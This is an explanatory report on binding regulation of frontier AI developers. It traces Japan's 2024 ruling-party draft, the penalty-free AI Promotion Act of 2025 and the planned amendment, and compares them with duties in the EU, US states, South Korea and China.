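# Binding regulation of large-scale AI developers: Japan's proposals and the rules of other jurisdictions

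## What is a binding duty on an AI developer, and who would bear it?

A binding duty on an AI developer is a legal obligation on the company that trains an AI model, with legal consequences for a breach. Until 2023, the companies that built the most capable models were subject mainly to general law, such as the law on fraud, product liability or personal data, and to their own promises. Since then, the European Union, China, South Korea and at least three American states have enacted duties written for AI companies. In Japan, members of a ruling-party working group drafted binding duties in February 2024, but the AI statute that parliament passed in May 2025 contains no penalties. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add both duties and penalties.

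### From the training run to the user

These laws mostly concern foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. To make a foundation model, a developer runs a vast quantity of text, images or other data through a program that makes predictions and adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, whenever the predictions are wrong. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable of its time.

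Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer can count it before anyone uses the model, which is why several laws use it to decide which models they cover. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The country's science ministry, quoted in ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026), said this was equivalent to running tens of thousands of graphics processors for several months. That estimate is consistent with the arithmetic, since 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach the threshold in about 145 days.

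An AI model may pass through several companies before it reaches a user. The Japanese education company Benesse, for example, offers its customers an AI helper for schoolchildren's free-choice research projects. The helper uses another company's AI system, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI rules. The company that trained the model is the developer. Benesse is a downstream integrator, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product, and the child is the user. A provider is whoever offers a model as a product or service. The provider is often also the developer, as with OpenAI, which both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT.

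Legislators divide this chain differently. EU law calls a company that places a model on the market its provider, and a company that puts AI to use a deployer. South Korea's act has one class for businesses that develop or improve AI and another for businesses that offer products or services made with existing AI. Two months after the act took effect, the science ministry was considering a third class, modelled on the European deployer, because critics could not tell who was responsible for what. ZDNet Korea reports that others worried the European term would include ordinary users of a service. These definitions matter because a duty placed on the wrong company in the chain requires it to do something it cannot do.

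### Why regulate the developer at all?

Most laws that affect AI govern how people use it. The AI Strategy Council's interim report mentions a Japanese case in which someone made a computer virus with generative AI. The Penal Code already forbids making viruses, with or without AI, so prosecutors need no new law to charge the offender. A country could rely on such laws and hold only the person who does the harm responsible.

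Some precautions are available only to the developer. Suppose that a foundation model can competently help someone make a nerve agent. An integrator such as Benesse can filter what its own product displays, but many other products use the same model, and whether the model can give this help depends on how the developer trained it. Only the developer can test the model before anyone outside the company has access, and only the developer can protect the weights from thieves, who could run a stolen copy without any integrator's filter. The developer can also change the model's behaviour, by training it further or by altering the service through which everyone else uses it. A law that applied only after a user had committed a crime would not require the developer to take any of these precautions.

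Another reason is that users cannot necessarily see what a developer did about risk during development, as the AI Strategy Council's interim report points out. If that information doesn't reach providers and customers, they may sell or use a system while misjudging its dangers.

The same document also gives the best reasons for caution. A provider may train a model further before offering it, which can change its abilities and make the developer's risk assessment out of date. A model still in the laboratory has no users to harm, and facts about it are often trade secrets, so the council wanted companies to share only what was necessary. Developers also increasingly publish their weights for anyone to download. They can test a model before publication, but afterwards they can no longer secure the weights or recall the copies. The argument for regulating developers still holds, but only for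 hazards that arise in training and reappear wherever the model is used. A provider such as Benesse would remain responsible for judging whether a study helper suits a ten-year-old.

### Soft law, hard law and co-regulation

Governments can ask or require companies to take the same precaution through several legal forms. One is soft law, which consists of guidelines and commitments that carry no legal penalty. Jiji Press' *ＡＩ事業者は学習データ開示＝政府、知財保護へ基本指針案* describes a current example, the Japanese government's draft code on intellectual property for generative AI businesses. No law requires a company to accept the code. A company that accepts it announces this on its website and notifies the government, then either follows each principle or explains why it does not.

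Hard law consists of statutes whose breach has legal consequences. The AI Strategy Council's interim report compares it with voluntary guidelines. Hard law is more likely to have effect because officials can enforce it with penalties. But legislators must define precisely what they forbid, which takes time in a field that changes monthly, and the council feared that law-abiding Japanese firms would avoid research that the law in fact allowed. Guidelines are quick to revise and do less damage to innovation, but they depend on the goodwill of the companies.

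The council also saw an option between the two, in which a statute names a duty but attaches no penalty, on the theory that companies will respect an act of parliament. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is of this type. According to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a Cabinet Office briefing, businesses "must cooperate" with the state's AI measures, and the state may investigate, guide and advise them. A company that declines to cooperate faces no fine, so the duty is legal in form but not binding in the sense used here. The planned amendment would make it binding through indirect penalties, which punish a company for disobeying an official order or a demand for information, not for the unsafe conduct itself.

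In co-regulation, the statute sets general duties, industry writes the detailed standards and the state supervises. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024), the ruling-party group's draft, applied this approach to foundation models. Parliament would require, for example, safety testing in high-risk areas. Companies or their trade associations would then define adequate testing in a published standard or code of conduct. Each company would report regularly on its compliance, and the government would review the reports, publish its findings and demand corrections where necessary. EU product law has long worked in a similar way, with standards bodies filling in the detail behind the CE mark. Engineers can revise a standard faster than parliament can amend a statute, but the companies under supervision write the standards for their own conduct, so the approach depends heavily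 on how critically officials examine those standards.

A binding duty can apply before a model is released or after it causes harm, and this timing matters as much as the duty's form. A developer that skips a test required before release breaches its duty even if the model never hurts anyone. Duties after harm require the company to report the harm, repair it or pay compensation. They spare developers whose models never cause trouble and give the rest some reason to take care. They work poorly when the harm could be a mass poisoning, since the damages might exceed what any company can pay and no payment would undo the deaths. Duties before release require officials to decide what to demand based on predicted dangers, and some of those predictions will be wrong.

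### The duties that recur

Five kinds of duty turn up again and again in the statutes and drafts, in different combinations and with different force.

1. Testing for severe risks. Before release, and often afterwards, the developer examines whether the model could help someone to build a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems, or could act dangerously without instruction. A common method is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.
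2. Publishing a safety framework. This is the developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Once it is public, outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its word.
3. Securing weights. The developer protects the weights against hackers and against its own staff, for instance by limiting access to those whose work requires it.
4. Reporting incidents. When something goes seriously wrong, the developer informs the authorities within a fixed time. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) gives the periods that Japan's planners took as reference points: generally 15 days in California, and 72 hours under New York and Illinois laws due in 2027.
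5. Submitting to inspection or audit. Officials or independent examiners look at documents, systems or premises for themselves.

Inspection checks whether a company has carried out the other four duties, but unlike them it does not itself make AI safer. Companies have more reason to dislike it than the other duties, because an inspector may see trade secrets. Japan's government had not decided by late November 2026 whether to seek a power to enter premises.

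### The promises that came first

Legislators did not invent this list. Much of it comes from two voluntary instruments of 2023.

In July of that year President Biden's administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies that White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names. Eight more followed in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would:

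- red-team their models internally and externally, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and the capacity of models to copy themselves;
- work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
- invest in protecting unreleased weights against outside attack and insider theft;
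- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
- develop watermarks or other means of showing that sound or images came from AI;
- publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how it fared in safety tests;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
- build frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Two clauses limited these promises. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the most advanced ones at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so those commitments excluded products already on sale. The companies also meant the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

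The second instrument was largely Japan's work. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and after the Hiroshima summit that May, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process to develop common rules for generative AI. The process produced guiding principles for everyone who handles AI and a code of conduct for developers. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December 2023. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" in support.

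The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Several repeat the American promises, in places almost word for word. Others go further. Developers should test at several points in a model's life, keep records that let others trace their decisions, document incidents after release and share relevant information with public authorities. They should also adopt and disclose a risk management policy, which is another term for a safety framework. Like the White House, the G7 governments offered the code as guidance to follow while they developed "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

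At least one of the two texts contains an earlier version of four of the five duties. Neither text gives any official a right to inspect. Both provide for outside testers, but the developer chooses them and decides how much they see.

The G7 tried to fill part of that gap with public reporting. At its request, the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, built a reporting system around the eleven actions and opened it in February 2025. Organisations answer structured questions about how they assess risks, handle incidents and share information, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, participants renew their reports every year and attest that the reports are accurate to the best of their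 knowledge. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* stresses that the OECD does not certify organisations by listing them.

A revised version followed on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). The launch list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. It did not include Meta, or Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round. All three can still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but they are not required to.

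### Where binding duties exist

The table below includes laws that place duties on developers, including in their role as providers, and attach legal consequences to a breach. China's rules of August 2023 qualify because they cover developers as providers. Companies that offer generative AI services are subject to state supervision and fines, as Tonomura and colleagues noted. Japan's government hopes to pass its amendment in the ordinary parliamentary session of 2027, according to *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report by Vietnam's state radio, VOV.

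| Jurisdiction | Binding duties on developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | In force |
| United States, federal | Absent |
| California | In force |
| New York and Illinois | Enacted for 2027 |
| South Korea | In force |
| China | In force |
| United Kingdom | Absent |
| Japan | Proposed |

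## What did the ruling-party working group propose in February 2024?

On 16 February 2024, four lawyers (Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano) and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, presented a plan for regulating frontier AI developers to the AI project team of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling party. Masaki Taira, a member of the lower house, led the project team, and the five presenters were volunteers in a working group under it. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the research arm of a Tokyo law firm, describes the plan as a "private proposal". It was a draft for discussion, and nobody introduced it in parliament as a bill.

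The 2024 draft outlines a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI" in nineteen slides. The outline has five headings, most of them followed by a list of unsettled questions.

### The information Japan might not get

Tonomura and colleagues began by comparing Japan with the EU, China and the United States. They concluded that all three were moving from guidelines to law while Japan still relied mainly on guidelines. The EU had reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. China's rules on generative AI were already in force. The American evidence was the weakest. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, as Tonomura and colleagues acknowledged, and the other American measure was a rule that the Commerce Department had proposed on 29 January, less than three weeks earlier.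 The rule would make American cloud companies report on customers who train certain powerful models, and breaking it would be a crime.

The working group then described two ways in which the lack of a law could hurt Japan. In one, a company from an emerging economy outside the Hiroshima AI Process builds a frontier model, and a service in Japan uses it. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, or about how the company handles information, so it cannot assess the risk. The group warned that this might become a serious economic security issue.

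In the other scenario, an American or European developer normally follows the Hiroshima code and voluntarily gives the Japanese government some information. When something goes wrong, the company responds first to the regulators who have legal powers over it, so American and European officials receive detailed accounts before the Japanese government receives a less complete one. Harm in Japan may spread in the meantime.

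Both scenarios concern what the government knows, and neither involves a developer that behaves less safely because Japan has no law. They support a duty to report and a power to ask questions, but they do little to justify the compulsory safety testing that the draft also contains. The scenario with the Western developer is more convincing, because a company with many Japanese customers has something to lose if it ignores the Japanese government. A company with no office or assets in Japan could ignore a Japanese demand for information as easily as a guideline.

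Something close to the unknown-model scenario occurred in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model. According to *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (Habuka, 2025), the government warned its ministries that DeepSeek stored data on servers in China, but did not specifically restrict private use. Many technology companies were already offering adapted versions of the model because DeepSeek had published the weights. A reporting duty might have helped officials learn more about how DeepSeek trained the model, but it would not have given them control over copies that Japanese companies already held.

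### Seven duties for designated companies

Under the draft, the state would designate certain companies as "specified AI foundation model developers" based on the scale and purpose of their models. The duties that follow would apply only to these companies. According to the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, the working group did not intend to cover small models or startups.

A designated developer would have to set up the staff, procedures and systems needed for each of seven tasks, such as safety testing. It would not have to prove that its model met a legal standard of safety. The working group took the tasks from the White House commitments of 2023 and set the two lists side by side, roughly as follows.

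| White House commitment | Duty in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Red-team models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security risks | Test safety internally and externally, for AI in particularly high-risk areas |
| Work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Share risk information among companies and government |
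| Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses | Promote the detection and reporting of weaknesses by third parties |
| Enable users to recognise AI-generated sound and images | Adopt a way of notifying users that generative AI is in use |
| Publish capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Publish capabilities and limits |
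| Give priority to research on societal risks | Promote research on societal risks |
| Build frontier systems that address society's greatest challenges | None |

Leaving out the last commitment was sensible, because an official can check whether a company protects its weights but could hardly judge whether it has done enough to help cure cancer. The draft instead gives the state the aim of solving social problems. The government would promote the use of AI, subsidise research, train and attract specialists, and strengthen Japan AISI, the newly founded AI Safety Institute.

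The testing duty is vaguer than the American promise behind it, which named hazards including biological and cyber threats. The duty's phrase "particularly high-risk areas" could mean hazards of that kind or sectors such as medicine, and the developer of a general-purpose model would run quite different tests under each reading.

The draft also does not require developers to hold back a dangerous model. A developer could test its model thoroughly, find that it can help someone make a nerve agent, tell the government, publish the finding and release the model anyway without neglecting any of the seven tasks. An industry code might forbid the release, but the draft does not require it to. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute notes that, unlike the EU's rules, the draft does not envisage immediate bans on particular models or services because of their content.

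### From industry codes to penalties

Under the draft's co-regulation, industry codes would set details such as how often and on what scale a developer must red-team, and how strong its cybersecurity must be. Tonomura and colleagues expected industry to borrow from the EU's AI Act and from American guidance. They had not decided how much freedom to allow in writing the codes. Options included entrusting the work to private standards bodies, as EU product law does, and drawing up codes in discussion with affected groups, as the European Commission does under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They also asked whether private bodies should certify developers.

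Developers would report regularly to the state or to a third party such as Japan AISI. Officials could consult affected groups before publishing their review and requesting any corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further information and inspect the developer's premises.

As a final step, the state could impose criminal penalties and surcharges, which a Japanese agency can order without a criminal trial. Private certifiers could also suspend or withdraw a developer's certificate. But the slides are inconsistent about which conduct the state could punish. Both the supervision slide and the summary slide provide penalties for disobeying orders, but the former adds breaches of the reporting duty, while the latter refers only to breaches of "duties".

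The two wordings would have very different effects on a developer that does no red-teaming and reports this honestly. Under the narrower wording, it would face a penalty only if it later disobeyed an order, while the wider wording would let the state punish it for skipping the tests. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute read the draft in the narrower sense. Even that reading leaves a gap, because the slides allow officials to ask for corrections but do not specify who could issue a binding order, or when.

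### A model from online shopping

For this kind of co-regulation, the working group pointed to a Japanese law, the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms. Parliament passed it in 2020 to protect businesses that depend on large online marketplaces and app stores. The economy ministry designates platforms whose sales in Japan exceed a threshold. A designated platform must disclose its terms to the sellers who use it, set up procedures for dealing with them fairly, and send the ministry an annual report assessing its own conduct. The ministry hears from sellers and others, then publishes an evaluation.

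This approach is attractive for AI because officials do not need to know in advance what good practice is. Companies describe their own practices, and the ministry can compare them publicly. A platform that treats sellers worse than its rivals do has to explain why, and the ministry can raise its expectations each year.

An AI developer's reports would be harder to check than an online marketplace's. A marketplace has thousands of sellers who know how it treats them and can tell the ministry if its report is misleading, but hardly anyone outside an AI company knows how well it protects its model weights or how seriously it tests for biological hazards. Third-party testing and inspection would therefore have to provide much of the checking that sellers' complaints provide for marketplaces.

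### What the authors left open

Tonomura and colleagues had no figure for AI developers equivalent to a platform's sales, which are fairly easy to measure. They suggested that scale and purpose could be measured by the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), the training data, and whether the model is general-purpose. They did not list training compute, the measure South Korea later adopted.

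They were also unsure how the state would identify the companies it needed to designate. It could require developers above the threshold to notify it, as the platform law does, and perhaps punish those that didn't. Or it could designate them on its own initiative, but officials cannot tell the size of an unpublished model from the outside, so the state might need the power to investigate companies not yet subject to the law.

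The working group also left open whether the law should apply only to models used in services offered in Japan. A law limited in this way would cover both of the group's scenarios, at least on paper, but not a dangerous model that a foreign developer had trained and not yet offered to anyone in Japan. The group left for later discussion the size of surcharges and fines, the conduct that would count as a crime, and the law's starting date. It had not decided whether developers should publish their compliance reports or only submit them.

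One item on their list was that the case for regulating "developers" of "foundation models" at all, including why it was necessary and permissible, still needed to be worked out.

### Hopes and objections

Press reports made the plan sound closer to becoming law than the slides did. In February 2024, Sugiyama and Komiya, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, relayed a newspaper story that the LDP would ask the government for a law on generative AI before the end of the year. According to the story, the project team would draft rules with criminal penalties for foundation model developers such as OpenAI. The rules were meant to address disinformation and the infringement of rights, but the two scenarios in the slides concern neither problem.

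BSA, a software trade association whose members included Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, replied in detail on 11 April with *Recommendations on the Draft Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI* (2024). It supported the draft's aims and welcomed co-regulation in principle, but objected to much of the content.

BSA's broadest objection was to the draft's focus on developers of foundation models. It wanted the law to concentrate on high-risk uses and to divide duties between the company that develops a system and the company that deploys it, since each knows things the other does not. In health care, for example, an AI system that schedules appointments poses little risk, but one that helps decide who qualifies for insurance reimbursement may do real harm. BSA therefore argued that requirements should depend on the use and not the "area". This argument is good for insurance but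 poor for someone using a model to help make nerve agents, because no deployer has chosen a high-risk use in that case.

BSA also asked the project team to remove independent external testing from the duties. It argued that employees who are separate from the development team could find the same problems without exposing trade secrets or security information to outsiders. Yet Microsoft and Amazon had both promised external red-teaming at the White House nine months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a company that tests voluntarily chooses the tester and the terms, and it may not have that choice under a legal duty.

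BSA had a stronger argument about audits. It feared that the duty on third-party detection of vulnerabilities might imply compulsory external audits when standards for auditing AI were immature. Companies had no reliable way to choose a competent auditor, and two auditors might measure the same system against different benchmarks. The fear may have come from loose drafting. One slide lists "detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties" as a duty, but the slide comparing the draft with the American text mentions only promoting such detection and reporting, which is much less than requiring an audit.

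Finally, BSA asked that officials conducting the review explain why they needed each piece of information and keep it confidential, and that developers be allowed to withhold anything that might contain trade secrets. Explanations and confidentiality would burden the government little, but the right to withhold would greatly weaken the review, because almost any useful fact about a frontier model might contain a trade secret. In the scenario of the Western developer in trouble, the company could lawfully refuse to give the Japanese government the details it was giving the US government.

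### What the party kept

The project team's white paper, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), carries the same date as BSA's comments, so the comments are very unlikely to have influenced it. It mainly aimed to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". It proposed that companies assess and reduce risks voluntarily under government guidelines, because rigid rules might fall behind the technology.

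The white paper still recommended that the government create a minimum legal framework for AI models with extremely large risks, taking into account the thinking behind the 2024 draft. An early chapter only calls for considering such rules, while the chapter on safety states that minimum legal duties on safety and transparency are necessary for AI whose development could endanger the public. The government was to decide which models and duties to include after studying foreign law and the Hiroshima process. For medicine, finance and automated driving, the white paper preferred a review of each sector's existing laws.

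The LDP reprinted the draft's one-page skeleton, including the penalties, as an annex, but its recommendations do not mention the seven duties, inspections or fines. The draft determined which models to cover by their scale and purpose. The recommendations use the size of a model's risk instead, which is closer to the public's concerns but harder to measure before release. The white paper called for a plan against disinformation by that summer but set no deadline for the law on high-risk models.

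In May, the government took up the subject from the party's volunteers. A Cabinet Office discussion paper included a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI.

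## Why did Japan pass an AI law without penalties in 2025?

In May 2024 the Japanese government was considering duties for developers of the most powerful models, similar to those in the working group's draft. A year later parliament passed a law with no special rules for those developers. Over that year the government's view of what a law was needed for had changed considerably, though its list of risks stayed nearly the same.

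### The officials' paper of May 2024

The AI Strategy Team (AI戦略チーム), the officials who coordinated AI policy across the ministries, set out their thinking in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). They started work in November 2023, after critics suggested that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might require regulation.

The team sorted companies by whether they develop AI or provide and use it, and by how much harm their AI could do. It considered a new law only for developers of AI with high potential impact and risk, such as large foundation models, partly because risks are hard to manage once a model is in wide use. The team wanted to leave low-risk developers, many of them startups and researchers, under guidelines. Makers of AI medical devices and self-driving cars already needed official approval under safety laws.

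The possible law would have set duties on managing risk and providing information through co-regulation, with a specialist body such as Japan AISI working out the details with industry. The team proposed considering a model's size and purpose together because it expected size alone to become a poor guide to capability. It also wanted the law to cover foreign developers, and to find ways to act against the supply and use of a model in Japan if its developer ignored the rules.

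The officials also listed objections. Compliance would cost money and might make companies too cautious, and developers overseas might ignore the rules. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it supervises. Officials who cannot see how a model works depend on the companies that built it, so the team wanted to gather specialists in a body like Japan AISI.

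The May 2024 paper separately discussed AI that people were likely to misuse. The state would investigate cases of harm, publish its findings and warn the public, much as a Japanese agency already did for security flaws in software. Some people also wanted the state to have the power to order improvements and name the companies responsible. The 2025 law includes the investigations but not the orders or any of the possible duties for high-risk developers.

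### What the companies asked for

A study group on AI rules began meeting under the AI Strategy Council in August 2024. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The study group included Tonomura and Ikegai, who had helped write the 2024 draft. It heard from fifteen companies, researchers and other bodies in three sessions.

The large American developers disagreed with one another at the last session, on 12 September, according to the minutes published by AI制度研究会 (2024). Google wanted the government to rely on existing laws, fill only the gaps, and regulate finished applications sector by sector. Meta argued that developers should not be responsible for damage caused by downstream companies that misused their models.

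Microsoft asked for more regulation than either. It proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, and requiring operators of computing infrastructure to hold a licence so that they could check whether a customer had given notice. It favoured a threshold based on training compute because an infrastructure operator can tell when a customer crosses it without inspecting the model. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want Japan's rules to match American and European ones, but its proposal would have addressed the working group's worry that Japan might know nothing about a powerful model in use there.

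NTT, Japan's largest telecoms company, preferred starting with guidelines, collecting cases of harm, and then legislating against the practices that caused them. This approach suits fraud and deepfakes, which produce many cases, each causing limited harm, but it works poorly for a chemical attack, because the first case may be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

Several members of the study group liked the idea of collecting cases first, although one said this was the hardest part. Another said that soft law alone lacked force, and that ministries should monitor companies and change the law where necessary. The group also heard a warning that exempting open-source models could create a loophole.

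### When to use the law

The council and the study group completed their interim report on 4 February 2025. Its central rule is that the state should respect companies' initiative and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to work. Where a sector already has its own law, the responsible ministry should try that law first.

Japan's slow adoption of AI was part of the case for restraint. In official figures cited by the interim report, 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, 46.8% in Japan used it for work, compared with about 84% in each of the other two countries. The council also noted a view that Japan lagged in developing AI, but it gave no investment figures to support this.

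Japan had no AI-specific law at the time, so these numbers are not evidence that regulation had held it back. They might support more regulation. In a survey of 620 people with little or no wish to use generative AI, 22% said they would want to use it if there were proper ways to monitor and audit its use. The council partly accepted this argument. It presented transparency and proper conduct as conditions for wider use, but it feared that strict duties would deter companies from building AI.

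Its best-known evidence of public mistrust was a KPMG survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. In Japan, 77% thought AI needed regulation, about average for the survey. In a separate survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against criminal and other misuse of AI.

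The public clearly wanted the state to act, but the surveys give little detail about which measures people wanted. Respondents who wanted tougher laws on misuse may have been thinking of fraudsters rather than developers such as OpenAI. The 77% could include both people who would be content with a law without penalties and people who would consider one useless.

To find out where new law might be needed, the council drew up a table of fourteen risks and the existing laws that dealt with each. Privacy violations, for example, come under the data protection law. The draft listed no law for two risks: harmful relationships between people and AI, and the loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across many kinds of task. The council added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures to the first after a member of the public suggested it. That act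 is a framework for public prevention work and does not require anyone to test a chatbot. The table therefore shows that some law exists for nearly every risk, but not that the law requires developers to prevent the harm.

Chemical and biological weapons do not appear in the table. The council mentioned them elsewhere, together with cyberattacks, and left the relevant ministries to consider what further measures national security required. The reasoning that led to a law without penalties therefore largely excluded the hazards for which developer duties are easiest to justify.

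The council did find two tasks that needed legislation. One was to give the government a central body for AI policy, with a plan and the authority to ask ministries for help. The other was to let the state seek information from companies in Japan and abroad, since it could not investigate serious incidents or monitor the industry without their cooperation.

American policy moved in the same direction. In May 2024 the officials pointed out that both the EU and the United States placed obligations on developers of large general-purpose models. On 20 January 2025, two weeks before the council finished its work, President Trump revoked the order that imposed the American obligations. The revocation cannot explain the lack of developer duties in the council's proposals, because its December draft already omitted them, but it left Japan's government with one fewer foreign example of such duties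 to respond to.

### Approval first, comments afterwards

The council and the study group met for half an hour on 26 December 2024 to consider the draft. According to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), nobody objected when Matsuo asked for approval. The clearest call for stronger regulation came from a member concerned with consumer problems, who described investment scams using deepfakes and asked for strict legal regulation of consumer fraud. Another member wanted ministries to check whether companies using AI in recruitment were obeying existing law. One member praised the draft for taking business into account.

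None of these members demanded duties for frontier model developers. The minutes summarize the discussion without naming speakers, so it is unclear whether Tonomura or Ikegai argued for their earlier plan. Matsuo said the state would gain some power to investigate while the detailed rules stayed flexible, so the choice was not simply between hard and soft law. At the same meeting, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill.

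The public consultation opened the next day and ran for four weeks. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, it drew 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. Individuals and organisations wanted noticeably different things, though people who answer consultations are not a representative sample, and many of these individuals were worried about copyright in particular.

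Many individuals thought existing laws and guidelines were inadequate and asked for regulation with penalties. They also wanted AI companies to be required to disclose their training data, and complained that the council had not heard from the people whose work was in that data. Organisations were more concerned that investigations and certification might become burdensome or expose trade secrets. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, argued that penalties could discourage research and that duties written into the law should be enough to make it effective.

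The telecoms company SoftBank was less confident in companies' goodwill. It warned that some foreign companies would weigh the penalties against the profits and operate in legal grey areas, which could ruin more careful Japanese competitors. It wanted the same rules to apply to foreign and Japanese companies.

The Cabinet Office replied to most comments by saying it had noted them. In response to the demands for penalties, it added examples of crimes that existing law covered. It also added topics for future guidelines, such as reducing improper outputs, sharing information about risks and supporting transparency about training data. Commenters had asked for binding rules on some of these topics.

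### What the Act asks of a developer

The AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Most of it concerns the government's own work. The first principle in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill was to maintain Japan's ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive. Four provisions matter most to developers.

Article 7 covers businesses that use AI in their activities, including those that develop or provide AI-based products and services. They must try to use AI actively to improve their work and create new industries, and they must cooperate with state and local government measures. OpenAI has the same duties under this article as Benesse, which offers an AI homework helper. The Act has no threshold for powerful models and does not require any company to test a model, secure its weights or report an incident.

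Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines, in line with international norms, for the proper development and use of AI. The guidelines are modelled mainly on the Hiroshima process, but they do not turn the Hiroshima code into law, since a company that ignores them breaks no specific rule and faces no sanction. Officials can revise them quickly, after only a short consultation. In its June 2026 comments on the government's AI plan, the Japan Association of New Economy objected to a consultation of less than a week and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines. The guidelines depend on companies' voluntary support, and companies may be less willing to follow a text that they had little time to discuss.

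Article 16 provides for investigations, in which the state gathers information on how people develop and use AI and analyses cases where improper development or use has violated people's rights or interests. Depending on what it finds, the state can give companies guidance, advice and information, and take other necessary measures, though these do not include punishing anyone or issuing binding orders.

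The Act's supplementary provisions require the government to review how the Act is working as circumstances change and to take any measures that prove necessary. A government that wanted to see whether cooperation would be enough could therefore pass the Act and keep the option of adding penalties later.

### When a company refuses

日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) summarizes the state's powers over companies under the Act as investigation, guidance and advice. Suppose criminals use a foreign company's model to hack into Japanese hospitals, and the developer refuses the Cabinet Office's request for its safety tests. Officials can ask again, advise the developer to strengthen its safeguards, and warn the public using information from other sources. They cannot fine the developer for refusing, enter its offices, order it to change the model or stop it from serving customers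 in Japan.

Publicity is the strongest of these tools. Article 16 is broad enough to let officials publish information about a case, possibly including the company's name. But Japan's Administrative Procedure Act makes compliance with administrative guidance voluntary and forbids officials from treating anyone unfavourably for not following it. Officials could therefore more easily defend naming a company to protect hospitals than to punish it for ignoring their guidance.

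Other laws may give the state more power. Japan's privacy commission, for instance, can demand a report from a company that handles personal data, and a company that refuses can face a fine. That power would help if patients' data had gone through the developer's service, but officials could not use it to find out how well the model writes malicious code, which they need to know to prevent the next attack.

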